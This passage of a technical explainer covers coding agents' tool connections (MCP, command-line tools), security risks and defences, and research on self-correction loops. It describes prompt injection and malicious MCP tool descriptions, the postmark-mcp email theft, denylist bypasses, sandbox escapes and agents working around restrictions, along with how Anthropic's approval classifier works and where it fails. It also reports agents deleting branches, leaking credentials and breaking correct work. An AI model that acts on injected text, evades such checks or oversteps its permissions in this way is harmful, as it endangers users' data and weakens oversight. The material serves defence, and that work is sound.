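Gemma's gain in success was too small to distinguish from chance. The results also depended on telling the model what each tool returns, such as a single record or a list. Without these hints, Gemma's success in code mode fell to 66.4 percent and Nemotron's to 16 percent, both well below plain MCP. Qwen hardly needed them. Rai wrote the hints by hand, but MCP has an optional field, `outputSchema`, in which a server can describe its results. Filling it in may make code mode more reliable, though Rai didn't test this.

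### MCP, built-in tools or the command line

An agent with a shell can often reach an outside service without MCP. GitHub, for example, has a command-line program, `gh`, that can open a pull request or read a bug report. Models' training data includes many examples of such programs, so the harness doesn't need to describe every operation. By one widely cited estimate, MCP uses 35 times as many tokens as equivalent command-line tools.

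*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven harnesses and five models. Each agent had to find an issue in a GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the repository afterwards instead of trusting the agent's report. In 13 cases the same harness and model completed the task both ways, so the researchers could compare the token counts directly.

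MCP used anywhere from 0.43 to 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Nine of the 13 ratios were between 0.61 and 1.30, which is within the normal variation between identical runs. The experiment therefore doesn't support any single figure for MCP's extra token use. Each method succeeded in 16 of 19 runs, and in 25 of 29 when the researchers repeated the runs on local models.

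The choice of harness made a much bigger difference. The median successful run used 14,660 tokens with Pi and 288,808 with qwen-code. Pi and another minimal harness, Tau, don't support MCP at all, yet they completed every run in the main experiment. They differ from the other harnesses in many ways, so their low token use may have little to do with the lack of MCP. But their success shows that MCP isn't necessary for a service with a good command-line program.

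The way a harness delivers tool descriptions may partly explain its token use. Hermes fetched them on demand and used a median of 70,836 tokens in its MCP runs, compared with 216,986 for four harnesses that sent all 44 GitHub descriptions with every request. Hermes was the only harness to fetch them on demand, so its other features could account for the difference. Claude Code was among the four, but this may partly reflect the experimental setup. The researchers ran version 2.1.220 mostly through a proxy, and according to Anthropic's documentation, versions before 2.1.304 turned off tool search behind some gateways.

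Connecting a server doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 21 runs had a working MCP server and other routes to the repository. The agent relied entirely on the MCP tools in only six of them, and telling it which interface to use made little difference. Removing the credentials for the other routes worked better. Configuration errors can also go unnoticed. In one run, the server had a faulty credential and GitHub rejected every call, but the agent still finished with a partial result. The logs showed no error, and the only sign of the problem was a remark in the agent's closing message.

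The third option is the harness's built-in tools for searching and editing files. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain shell with five other designs, including one that added such tools. Three models each attempted 65 bug fixes ten times with each design, 11,700 runs in total. The designs offered similar capabilities and had similar overall success rates.

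The built-in tools made success more consistent. The researchers measured how often nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, this rate rose from 2 percent with only a shell to 9.4 percent with the added tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 gained at most about three percentage points. Another design, in which the agent wrote Python code instead of making separate tool calls, cut token use by up to 56 percent with similar success.

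Built-in tools and a shell are usually enough for work inside the repository. For an outside service, a command-line program is a good choice if a mature one exists and the agent can log in to it. MCP is more useful when there is no such program or the application has no shell. It can also suit organisations that want to manage access in one place. In Claude, for example, an administrator can authorise an MCP server once for the whole company.

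### Who governs the protocol

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation, which also looks after the `AGENTS.md` format for project instructions, is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects. Changes to MCP begin as public proposals, which working groups discuss. The Model Context Protocol (2025) release of November 2025 formalised this structure and set out how well the official libraries must support the protocol.

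The July 2026 revision added the twelve-month deprecation policy. A major proposal also can't become final until the project's shared test suite includes a test for it, according to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate. These rules should make another abrupt change less likely, but they apply only to the specification. They don't ensure that the thousands of servers other people write are well made or trustworthy.

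Other protocols standardise different connections. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, covers how one agent finds another and gives it a task. The Agent Client Protocol, from the makers of the Zed code editor, connects editors to coding agents, so a developer can use the same agent in different editors. A single product can use all three. An editor might start a coding agent through the Agent Client Protocol, and that agent might read a bug report through MCP and pass part of the work to another company's agent through Agent2Agent.

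## Limiting what a connected agent can do

Suppose the library's developer has connected her agent to the bug tracker and the loan database. Any member can file a bug report, so the agent reads text from strangers. It also holds the credentials (passwords or digital keys) that open the database, and it can take actions such as running commands or posting a public reply.

### Why a connection adds risk

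The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and send information out. Each of these abilities is useful, and the danger comes mostly from combining them. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations explains that an attacker who controls one piece of text such an agent reads can trick the model into finding private data and sending it away. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft.

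The risk depends on the combination of tools in a session. A tool that searches emails is fairly harmless alone, but less so if the agent can also post to the web. An agent with an unrestricted shell already has much of this risk without MCP, but MCP makes such combinations easier to assemble because users routinely connect several servers at once.

Agents can also do damage with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents inside the company, including an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster. Limiting what an agent can reach helps with or without an attacker, because the limit applies regardless of why the agent acts.

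### How connections fail

**Prompt injection** is text in the data an agent reads that the model mistakes for instructions. It works because the user's request and the tool results arrive in the same context, and models can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. The agent may then use the developer's credentials to act for whoever wrote the text. No fix within the model is complete. A harness can scan tool results and warn the model about suspicious ones, or require approval for more actions once the agent has read something untrusted.

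**Misleading tool descriptions** cause a similar problem, because the harness puts those in the context too. The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a demonstration of this in its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026). Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server, and the malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's messages. The simplest remedy is to keep unfamiliar servers out of sessions that handle private data.

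MCP also lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only. But the server's developer writes the labels, and a tool labelled read-only can still delete files. The specification requires clients to distrust labels from untrusted servers.

**A trusted server can change.** A user usually approves a server once, when connecting it, and the NSA warns that its abilities can often change afterwards without a new approval. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server first showed a harmless description and later replaced it. A team can install a fixed version of a local server and review each update, but the operator of a remote server can change it at any time, so the harness needs to detect changed descriptions and request approval again.

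**Over-broad credentials** increase the damage a small mistake can do. The NSA reports that users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools access to all their public and private repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private content into a public repository. The remedy is a credential that covers only the repository the agent is working on.

The programs that connect agents to services have **ordinary bugs**, such as running outside input as a command. The usual remedies are to check inputs, install updates and avoid abandoned projects. Many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, according to the NSA.

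### Disclosed cases

The best-known bug was in `mcp-remote`, a program that lets applications built for local MCP servers connect to remote ones. It didn't properly check a login address supplied by the remote server, so connecting to a malicious server could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-6514* (published 9 July 2025), lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. The security company JFrog, which found the flaw, rates its severity 9.6 out of 10 and advises users to upgrade to version 0.1.16. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires clients to reject dangerous types of login address and never to open one through a shell.

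The second case is MCP Inspector, which developers use to test their servers. One part of the program accepted requests meant to come from another part without checking who had sent them, so an outsider could run commands on the developer's machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) dates the disclosure to 13 June 2025, rates the severity at 9.4 and lists version 0.14.1 as the fix.

The third was deliberate. Someone published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and passed it off as a product of the email service Postmark. According to Postmark, the publisher used the first 15 versions to build trust, and version 1.0.16 secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week and that the publisher had copied a legitimate project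 and added a single line.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the package was uploaded on 15 September 2025 and the malicious version followed on 17 September. If those dates are right, the many earlier versions without the malicious code were released over only two days. The package is no longer on npm, but its removal did not protect people who had already installed it. Postmark told those users to remove it, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

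Coding agents have security flaws of their own. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes two in Claude Code. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. A separate flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious repository steal credentials at the same stage. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model or needed an unsafe mode, so these vulnerabilities were in the surrounding software.

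### What the authorisation rules protect

MCP's authorisation rules control who can use a remote server and for what. They are optional, and they don't cover local servers that run as ordinary programs on the user's machine, which take their credentials from its settings. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token, a digital pass that proves permission. The server refuses, and its reply leads the client to the right login service. It should also list the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs.
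2. The client opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves the scopes.
3. The login service issues a token for that particular server.
4. The client includes the token in every request, and the server checks that the token was meant for it.

If the developer's agent starts with permission to read bug reports and later tries to post a reply, the server can refuse the request and name the missing scope. The client then asks her to grant it.

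These rules mainly contain the damage from a stolen or misused token. A token for the bug tracker shouldn't work on the loan database, and a server must not pass the token it receives on to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that login services issue short-lived tokens but doesn't require it. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, so only that list limits the access it requests.

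A token shows that the agent may read a bug report but doesn't verify the report's contents. If a stranger hides instructions in the report, a correctly authorised server will still deliver them. Better tokens would not have stopped `postmark-mcp` either, because its users had knowingly given it permission to send their email.

### Read-only access and narrow credentials

The first choice is whether the agent needs to change anything. With read-only access to the bug tracker, the library's agent can study the complaint but can't close it or post a reply, so a person has to do that. About 17 percent of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, according to the Model Context Protocol post. The restriction has to come from the credential or the server's code, since a read-only label doesn't enforce anything. Read-only access still leaves the private data readable, and another tool in the session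 could send it out.

When the agent needs to make changes, its credential can be limited to one repository or one kind of operation. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends separating the routes for reading and writing. The library could also give the agent a test database with invented members, so the agent would have no real borrowing records to leak.

Another option is to keep the main credential away from the agent. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the GitHub credential stays outside the agent's environment, so malicious code in that environment can't steal it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a separate program that checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing code only to its assigned branch, and then attaches the real credential.

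Narrow access takes time to set up and interrupts the user when a task needs more, but it can greatly reduce successful attacks. Rashidi cites the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks every tool call against a fixed policy before the call runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6 percent to zero. This result assumes that nobody compromises the checking program. A policy that refused every call would also reduce the rate to zero, so the result is only useful alongside a measure of how much legitimate work the policy allows.

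### Sandboxes and network limits

Some users try to make the shell safe with a denylist, a list of forbidden commands. This works poorly because there are usually many ways to write the same command. In a study that Rashidi summarises, an automated system looked for ways around 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found gaps in between 69 and 98.6 percent of them, depending on the type of bypass. Laboratories also reported in 2026 that their agents sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, even when there was no attacker.

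A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system blocks access to files and networks outside set limits, however the agent words its command. It needs to limit both, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change files outside the sandbox and use them to escape.

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use, because Claude Code no longer needed approval for commands that stayed inside the limits. That figure measures convenience more than safety. The built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs, and Anthropic warns that MCP servers and file-editing tools still run directly on the user's machine. The library's developer might turn on the sandbox and wrongly assume that it also restricts her database connection.

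To restrict everything, she can run the whole agent in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the system, or in a virtual machine, which simulates a complete computer and gives the strongest separation. Either takes more work to set up. Isolation can also slow the agent down, though one research system that Rashidi reviews added less than 30 percent to the time taken by most of the requests its developers tested.

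A sandbox doesn't protect the files that the agent has permission to edit, so a bad change to the library's code can still end up in the pull request. Containers can also have weaknesses. In the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark, researchers built known flaws into containers, and capable models could find and exploit them.

Codex runs with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This closes the easiest way for data to leave, but it also prevents the agent from downloading a missing software package or looking up online documentation. A compromise is to send all traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination. OpenAI does this when its own staff use Codex, allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

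An agent can still send private data to an approved destination. If the list includes GitHub, the agent could publish the library's private code in a public repository. Network limits therefore work best with narrow credentials. The files the agent reads also go to the company that runs the model, with or without a sandbox.

### Approval before risky actions

Asking the user before each action can be less safe than it sounds, because people get used to saying yes. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

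Anthropic tested the point with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

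| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have caught only six more commands, and 110 would have got past both. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the gap is large enough that routine prompts look like a weak defence.

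The classifier is part of auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Injected text in a tool result therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

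The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic reports that in tests from March 2026, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, or about four in every 1,000.

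Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models without auto mode was 0.09 percent, so the test gives little evidence of how much the classifier adds. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. The test designers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

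Auto-review uses a separate agent to judge any action that would cross the sandbox's limits. OpenAI says sessions with it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that it approves around 99 percent of the actions it reviews. As with the human figure, this rate doesn't show how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

Human approval probably works better for a few important decisions than for hundreds of small ones. The Claude Code users who rejected only 3 percent of permission prompts rejected 39 percent of the plans they saw. They may often have rejected a plan because they disliked the design rather than because they spotted a danger, but they were evidently reading the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

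### Logs

Logs let someone find out what happened and how far the damage went, although they don't stop an action. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where possible, a digital fingerprint of the result. MCP leaves the details of logging to each developer, and the NSA found that many servers record very little or nothing.

Credentials affect how useful the logs are. If an MCP server passes a user's token straight to another service, that service's log may attribute the request to the wrong source, which is one reason the protocol forbids this. If every agent in a team shares one credential, the log can't show which agent used it.

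Logging takes storage and staff time. It also creates another collection of sensitive data to protect, since a full record of the library agent's database queries could reveal what members borrow. Someone has to review the log or set up alerts for unusual activity. Fixing the renewal bug, for example, took a one-character change, so an agent that read 4,000 loan records along the way would deserve a closer look.

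## When self-correction helps and when it does harm

After editing code, an agent usually checks its work and revises it, a cycle researchers call a self-correction loop. It can check the code by rereading it or by running it. Rereading `today <= loan.due_date` in the library's code gives the agent only the model's own judgment of the line. Running the due-date test gives it execution feedback, which is evidence from the running program, such as a test result or an error message, and can contradict that judgment. Either check can lead the agent to repair a faulty change or break a correct one.

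### From self-critique to execution feedback

Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, established the basic approach to self-correction. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes comments on a failed attempt and keeps them in memory for the next one. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models mostly couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made the answers worse. A 2024 review by Kamoi and colleagues found no case in which a model had corrected itself using only feedback it was prompted to give itself, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

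*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that almost every new system for revising a model's output now relies on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or looking something up.

Models seem to be particularly bad at seeing their own mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes experiments by Tsui in which models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from someone else. The average failure rate was 64.5 percent across 14 non-reasoning models.

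Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so they already do some checking within a single reply. Asking them to look again seems to add little. On the RefineBench benchmark, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that repeated unaided revision raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.8 percent and lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 0.1 percent. When given feedback that named specific faults, the stronger models brought their answers close to perfect within five turns.

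Agents changed the self-correction loop more, because they can run the code themselves. But the loop still depends partly on the model's judgment, since the model decides which tests to write, how to interpret the results and when to stop.

### The same code, revised two ways

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared two self-correction methods fairly by giving both the same starting programs. It tested seven models on three Python benchmarks, for 21 combinations. One round of Self-Refine, in which the model relies on its own criticism, made the code less correct in 16 combinations, by up to 8.07 percentage points, and improved it in only four. Self-Debug, in which the model sees what happens when the code runs, improved it in 16 combinations, by up to 9.57 points, and left the other five unchanged. Self-Refine also used more tokens.

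Self-criticism does harm mainly because a model asked to find faults tends to find some. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, critic models invented flaws in working programs, and the model then introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. A smaller, cheaper critic model made this worse, and it raised the total cost because the loop ran for more rounds.

A needless fix is often harmless, though. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six recent models review short programs and collected 406 fixes they proposed for programs labelled correct. Of these fixes, 17.5 percent failed the tests or didn't run. Some of the programs labelled correct turned out to have real defects, and excluding those programs raised the figure to 28.9 percent.

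### The break-even point

Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how likely the code is to be correct already. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, express this with three probabilities:

- *q* is the chance that the code is correct now.
- *a* is the chance that a revision repairs the code if it is wrong.
- *b* is the chance that a revision breaks the code if it is correct.

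After one more round, the code is correct if it was correct and stayed that way, or if it was wrong and the revision repaired it. The new chance of correctness is therefore q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a. Subtracting q gives the expected change:

expected change = (1 − q)a − qb

This is zero when q = a/(a + b). Above that point, another round does more harm than good on average.

Suppose a revision repairs 40 percent of wrong programs and breaks 5 percent of correct ones. It then helps on average only if less than 88.9 percent of the programs (0.40/0.45) are already correct. If 600 of 1,000 programs are correct, another round repairs 160 and breaks 30, a gain of 13 percentage points. If 950 are correct, it repairs 20 and breaks 47.5 on average, a loss of 2.75 points. The repair and breakage rates are the same in both cases, but the second has more correct programs to break and fewer wrong ones to repair.

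If a and b never changed, repeated rounds would move the share of correct programs towards 88.9 percent, whether it started above or below that level. In practice the repair rate a tends to fall, because the easy repairs come first. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed repair loops in three models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that 53 percent of the total gain came at the first attempt. In between 38 and 49 percent of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program ten times. If a falls to 5 percent while b stays at 5 percent, the break-even point drops to 50 percent.

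The value of b is the rate at which the model finds fault with correct code, multiplied by the rate at which its fix then breaks that code. In Farrag's experiment, models rejected 16 percent of the correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix. If 17.5 percent of the fixes break the code, b is about 0.028. A lower rate of false alarms or a harness that discards failing fixes would reduce b.

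Nobody knows q exactly for a single change, but test results help to estimate it. When a relevant test fails, q is close to zero and another round of revision can do little harm. When all the tests pass, q is usually much higher, which makes an unnecessary revision most dangerous.

### What happened under forced revision

Gao and colleagues tested whether correct code stays correct through repeated revision. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, revise faulty versions of 30 short Python functions three times each. They used six kinds of feedback and repeated each combination of function and feedback five times, which produced 900 trajectories, or sequences of revisions. They checked each version for correctness with tests that the model never saw.

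The results for four kinds of feedback show how much the pattern varied:

| Feedback given to the model | Correct after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current failure trace | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Current pass or fail only | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated failure trace | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| None | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

A failure trace here lists the number of tests passed and up to three failing cases. Current traces gave the best first-round results by a wide margin, but this advantage was gone after the second round. Meanwhile, the share of runs that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0 to 84.7 percent. Counting a run as solved if any version was correct would therefore have shown an improvement.

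These percentages imply the values of a and b for that second round. Of the 150 runs with current traces, 123 were correct after the first round and 27 were wrong. The second round repaired four of the 27 and broke 26 of the 123, so a was about 0.15, b about 0.21 and the break-even point about 0.41. Since 82 percent of the programs were already correct, well above the break-even point, the model should have stopped after the first round.

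The other rows don't show the same collapse, so the experiment doesn't prove that second rounds are harmful in general. It also forced the model to continue, whereas a real agent can stop.

### Outdated and false feedback

Comparing later rounds in these trajectories is difficult, because the feedback affects which programs become correct in the first place. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment from fixed starting points. For 27 of the functions, they saved one wrong version and one correct version, then gave the model a single revision with different kinds of feedback. The model could return the code unchanged. They ran this with the 7B model and a larger one, Qwen2.5-14B, with 135 attempts for each kind of feedback. The table gives the number of correct programs that each model broke:

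| Feedback on a correct program | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail only | 0 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| Current trace | 5 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| None | 0 of 135 | 10 of 135 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated trace | 2 of 135 | 17 of 135 |
| Outdated failure trace | 12 of 135 | 34 of 135 |

The outdated trace came from the wrong version of the same function. The 14B model broke 25.2 percent of correct programs when given this trace and 3.0 percent when given a current one. That 22.2-point difference was statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0 points), but none of the comparisons for the 7B model were. Neutral text also did a fair amount of damage with the 14B model, so part of the harm probably comes from giving the model a long text and a chance to edit.

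In one task, the function had to encode a message by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet. An earlier version had shifted letters by 12. When given the old failure report, the 7B model changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five attempts. The report's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, but the report was about code that had since been replaced.

Real agents can have the same problem, because an old test result stays in the context after an edit fixes the fault. The library's agent might fix the renewal rule, lose track of the order of events during compaction, and conclude from the old result that renewing on the due date still fails. It might then loosen the check again, which would let members renew a day late.

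Feedback can also be false from the start. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models in Claude Code on 365 tasks. Each agent started with verifiably correct work, then was told in a message or file that this work had caused a later problem. The agent could find evidence supporting the work but couldn't reach the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. The worst-performing model damaged correct work in 60 percent of its runs. One agent removed a website's security certificate even though it had recognised that doing so would disable the site's encrypted connections. Stronger models often did their damage after finding the supporting evidence, so better investigation alone wouldn't have prevented it.

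The controlled experiments by Gao and colleagues used old, small models on single functions from a public benchmark, which may have been in the models' training data. The researchers also tested a set of safeguards on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects, using four models, the largest of which had at least 32 billion parameters. Each model produced only four to 12 accepted results in 288 runs, and none of the effects were statistically significant. The formula holds for any model, but a and b need to be measured separately for current agents.

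### Models that approve their own mistakes

A model can also misjudge code by leaving wrong code alone. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to convert 60 short pieces of code from Python 2 to Python 3 without changing what they did. Twenty of the pieces contained traps. For example, `5 / 2` gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, and the change doesn't cause an error.

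The models changed the behaviour of the trap code in 262 of 660 attempts. The researchers then gave each model the old and new versions and asked whether they behaved the same. In 83 of the 262 cases, or 31.7 percent, the model wrongly said they did. Six models caught all of their errors, and one caught none. A model that rejected every conversion would also catch all its errors, so a high catch rate alone doesn't identify a good reviewer.

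The model that caught none sometimes explained the problem correctly. In one answer it wrote that the two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently, then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because the code used the same division sign. The review took place in a separate call, and the prompt didn't identify the code as the model's own, so bias towards its earlier answer can't easily explain the mistake. The model more likely made the same reasoning error twice. Several of the models were old, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

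Reviewing work repeatedly in the session that produced it doesn't seem to help. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A single review with the full session history found 28.3 percent of the errors. When the model reviewed a second time with its first review visible, it found 22.7 percent, and a larger share of its complaints were wrong. The drop in errors found was not statistically significant. A fresh session did better than the repeated review, though not reliably better than the single one.

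Extra checking also did not help in a full coding agent. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. After submitting a fix, the agent made up to three extra passes in which it could read the repository, run tests and revise. With these passes, it solved 184 bugs, compared with 189 without them, and took more than four times as many steps. Between 78 and 85 percent of the passes changed no code.

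This agent had execution feedback, but it wrote many of the tests itself. If it misunderstood the bug report, its test could contain the same misunderstanding, and a wrong fix could pass. Running each test twice, with and without the fix, improved the results. A test that passes both times has not reproduced the bug, so it is not evidence that the fix works. A search built around this check solved 264 bugs (52.8 percent), while eight independent attempts per bug solved 234 and used about twice as many steps. Without the double run, the search solved 47.4 percent.

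Training can also improve the tests a model writes. Mohsin and colleagues first trained a model on recorded repair attempts, then rewarded it for correct fixes and for tests that caught deliberately broken versions of a fix. The reward stage cut the share of wrong fixes that the model's tests accepted from 27 percent to 12.6 percent.

### What agents do after they have solved the task

Agents often keep working long after they have a correct fix. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a passing fix by its ninth step and then continued for ten more. For GPT-6 Luna, 36 percent of the steps came after the first passing fix.

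Much of this extra work is reasonable, because the agent has no access to the hidden tests that would show it has finished. About half to two-thirds of the extra steps went to checking, and most of the rest went to exploring the repository. Of the runs in which GPT-6 Luna reached a correct fix, it kept the fix to the end in 88 percent, broke and repaired it in 8 percent, and submitted broken code in the other 4 percent. Across all the models with this breakdown, 1 to 8 percent of such runs ended in broken code.

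*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found a similarly low rate of harm in an agent using Claude Sonnet and Haiku, where at most 2.9 percent of later rounds made the code worse. But the agent's loop stopped as soon as the code passed, so it could not break a passing solution.

On longer tasks, later rounds of self-correction have more working code to break. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) let agents repeat long programming tasks with feedback from the previous attempt. Agents improved a lot on the second attempt and less on the third. The benchmark also tracks whether features that worked before the task still work. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95 to 90 percent between the second and third attempts, while GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 95 to 100 percent.

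In some failed runs, the agent wrote a correct fix and then discarded it. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, examined 914 failures in which SWE-agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. In 97 of them, the agent had overwritten or corrupted an earlier edit that closely resembled the official fix. In five, the earlier edit was identical to that fix.

### Stopping rules and checkpoints

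The published remedies mostly take decisions away from the model and give them to the harness. Gao and colleagues combine four rules:

1. Every test result carries a fingerprint of the exact code and tests that produced it. If the code has changed since, the harness reruns the tests before anyone acts on the result.
2. At each round the model must choose to keep the code, replace it or hand the problem to a person. A garbled reply can't overwrite anything.
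3. The harness saves the last version that passed its checks, called a checkpoint, and goes back to it if a revision fails.
4. The loop ends when the current version passes an agreed check, and the model's own statement that it has finished isn't enough.

The researchers estimated the effect of different stopping rules by applying them to the 900 recorded trajectories. The "extra tests" in this table are a second set that the model couldn't see:

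| The loop stops when | Runs accepted | Accepted runs with wrong code | Runs accepted and correct | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model says it has finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 1.03 |
| The visible tests also pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 1.55 |
| The extra tests also pass | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% | 1.56 |
| A larger model approves, the extra tests pass and the feedback is current | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 2.27 |

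Requiring the visible tests to pass brought most of the benefit and added about half a round on average. It also increased the number of correct results, because runs that would have stopped too early continued. The strictest rule rejected nearly half of the correct results that the model's own judgment would have accepted. Part of that loss comes from the experiment's design, because in some runs the model never received current feedback. Where the observed error rate was zero, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, because there were only 30 tasks.

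A recorded run can't show how the model would have behaved under a different rule, so the researchers also ran 540 new attempts with and without the safeguards. Without them, the model broke 13 of 135 correct programs, and with them it broke none. But the safeguards also blocked some useful repairs, and the model fixed 93 of 135 wrong programs, down from 100. Overall, correct completions fell from 219 of 270 to 211. The safeguards failed the researchers' preset test, which allowed only a small loss of correct results. The drop in broken programs also wasn't statistically significant, because all 13 came from three tasks.

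That exchange is more worthwhile when most of the code entering the loop is already correct, as in routine maintenance, because preventing damage then matters more. If most of it is broken, losing seven repairs in 135 may outweigh the damage the safeguards prevent.

Another difficulty with checkpoints is choosing which version to restore. Kim and colleagues recovered all five discarded official fixes by saving each one when it appeared, but they identified them by comparison with the official answer, which a working agent doesn't have. As a substitute, they tried telling the agent when its edit agreed with edits from parallel runs. This raised GPT-5's success rate by 3 points, which could be chance, and the extra runs cost money.

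Stopping early can save steps when there is good evidence that a fix works. The search by Mohsin and colleagues ended as soon as a fix passed the double-run test, which happened on about 102 of the 500 bugs. Without that rule, the search solved the same number of bugs but averaged 728 steps per solved bug instead of 503. Mao and colleagues built a check into the harness that reduced the measured damage from false accusations by 74 percent. The check used signals from their benchmark, so a harness in ordinary use would need another way to recognise an unsupported accusation.

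Fresh evidence takes time to produce. Rerunning a 20-minute test suite, like the one in Khatri's study, after each of five edits would take 100 minutes. A harness can run a few relevant tests after each edit and the full suite at the end, but then a checkpoint may contain a fault that only the full suite would catch.

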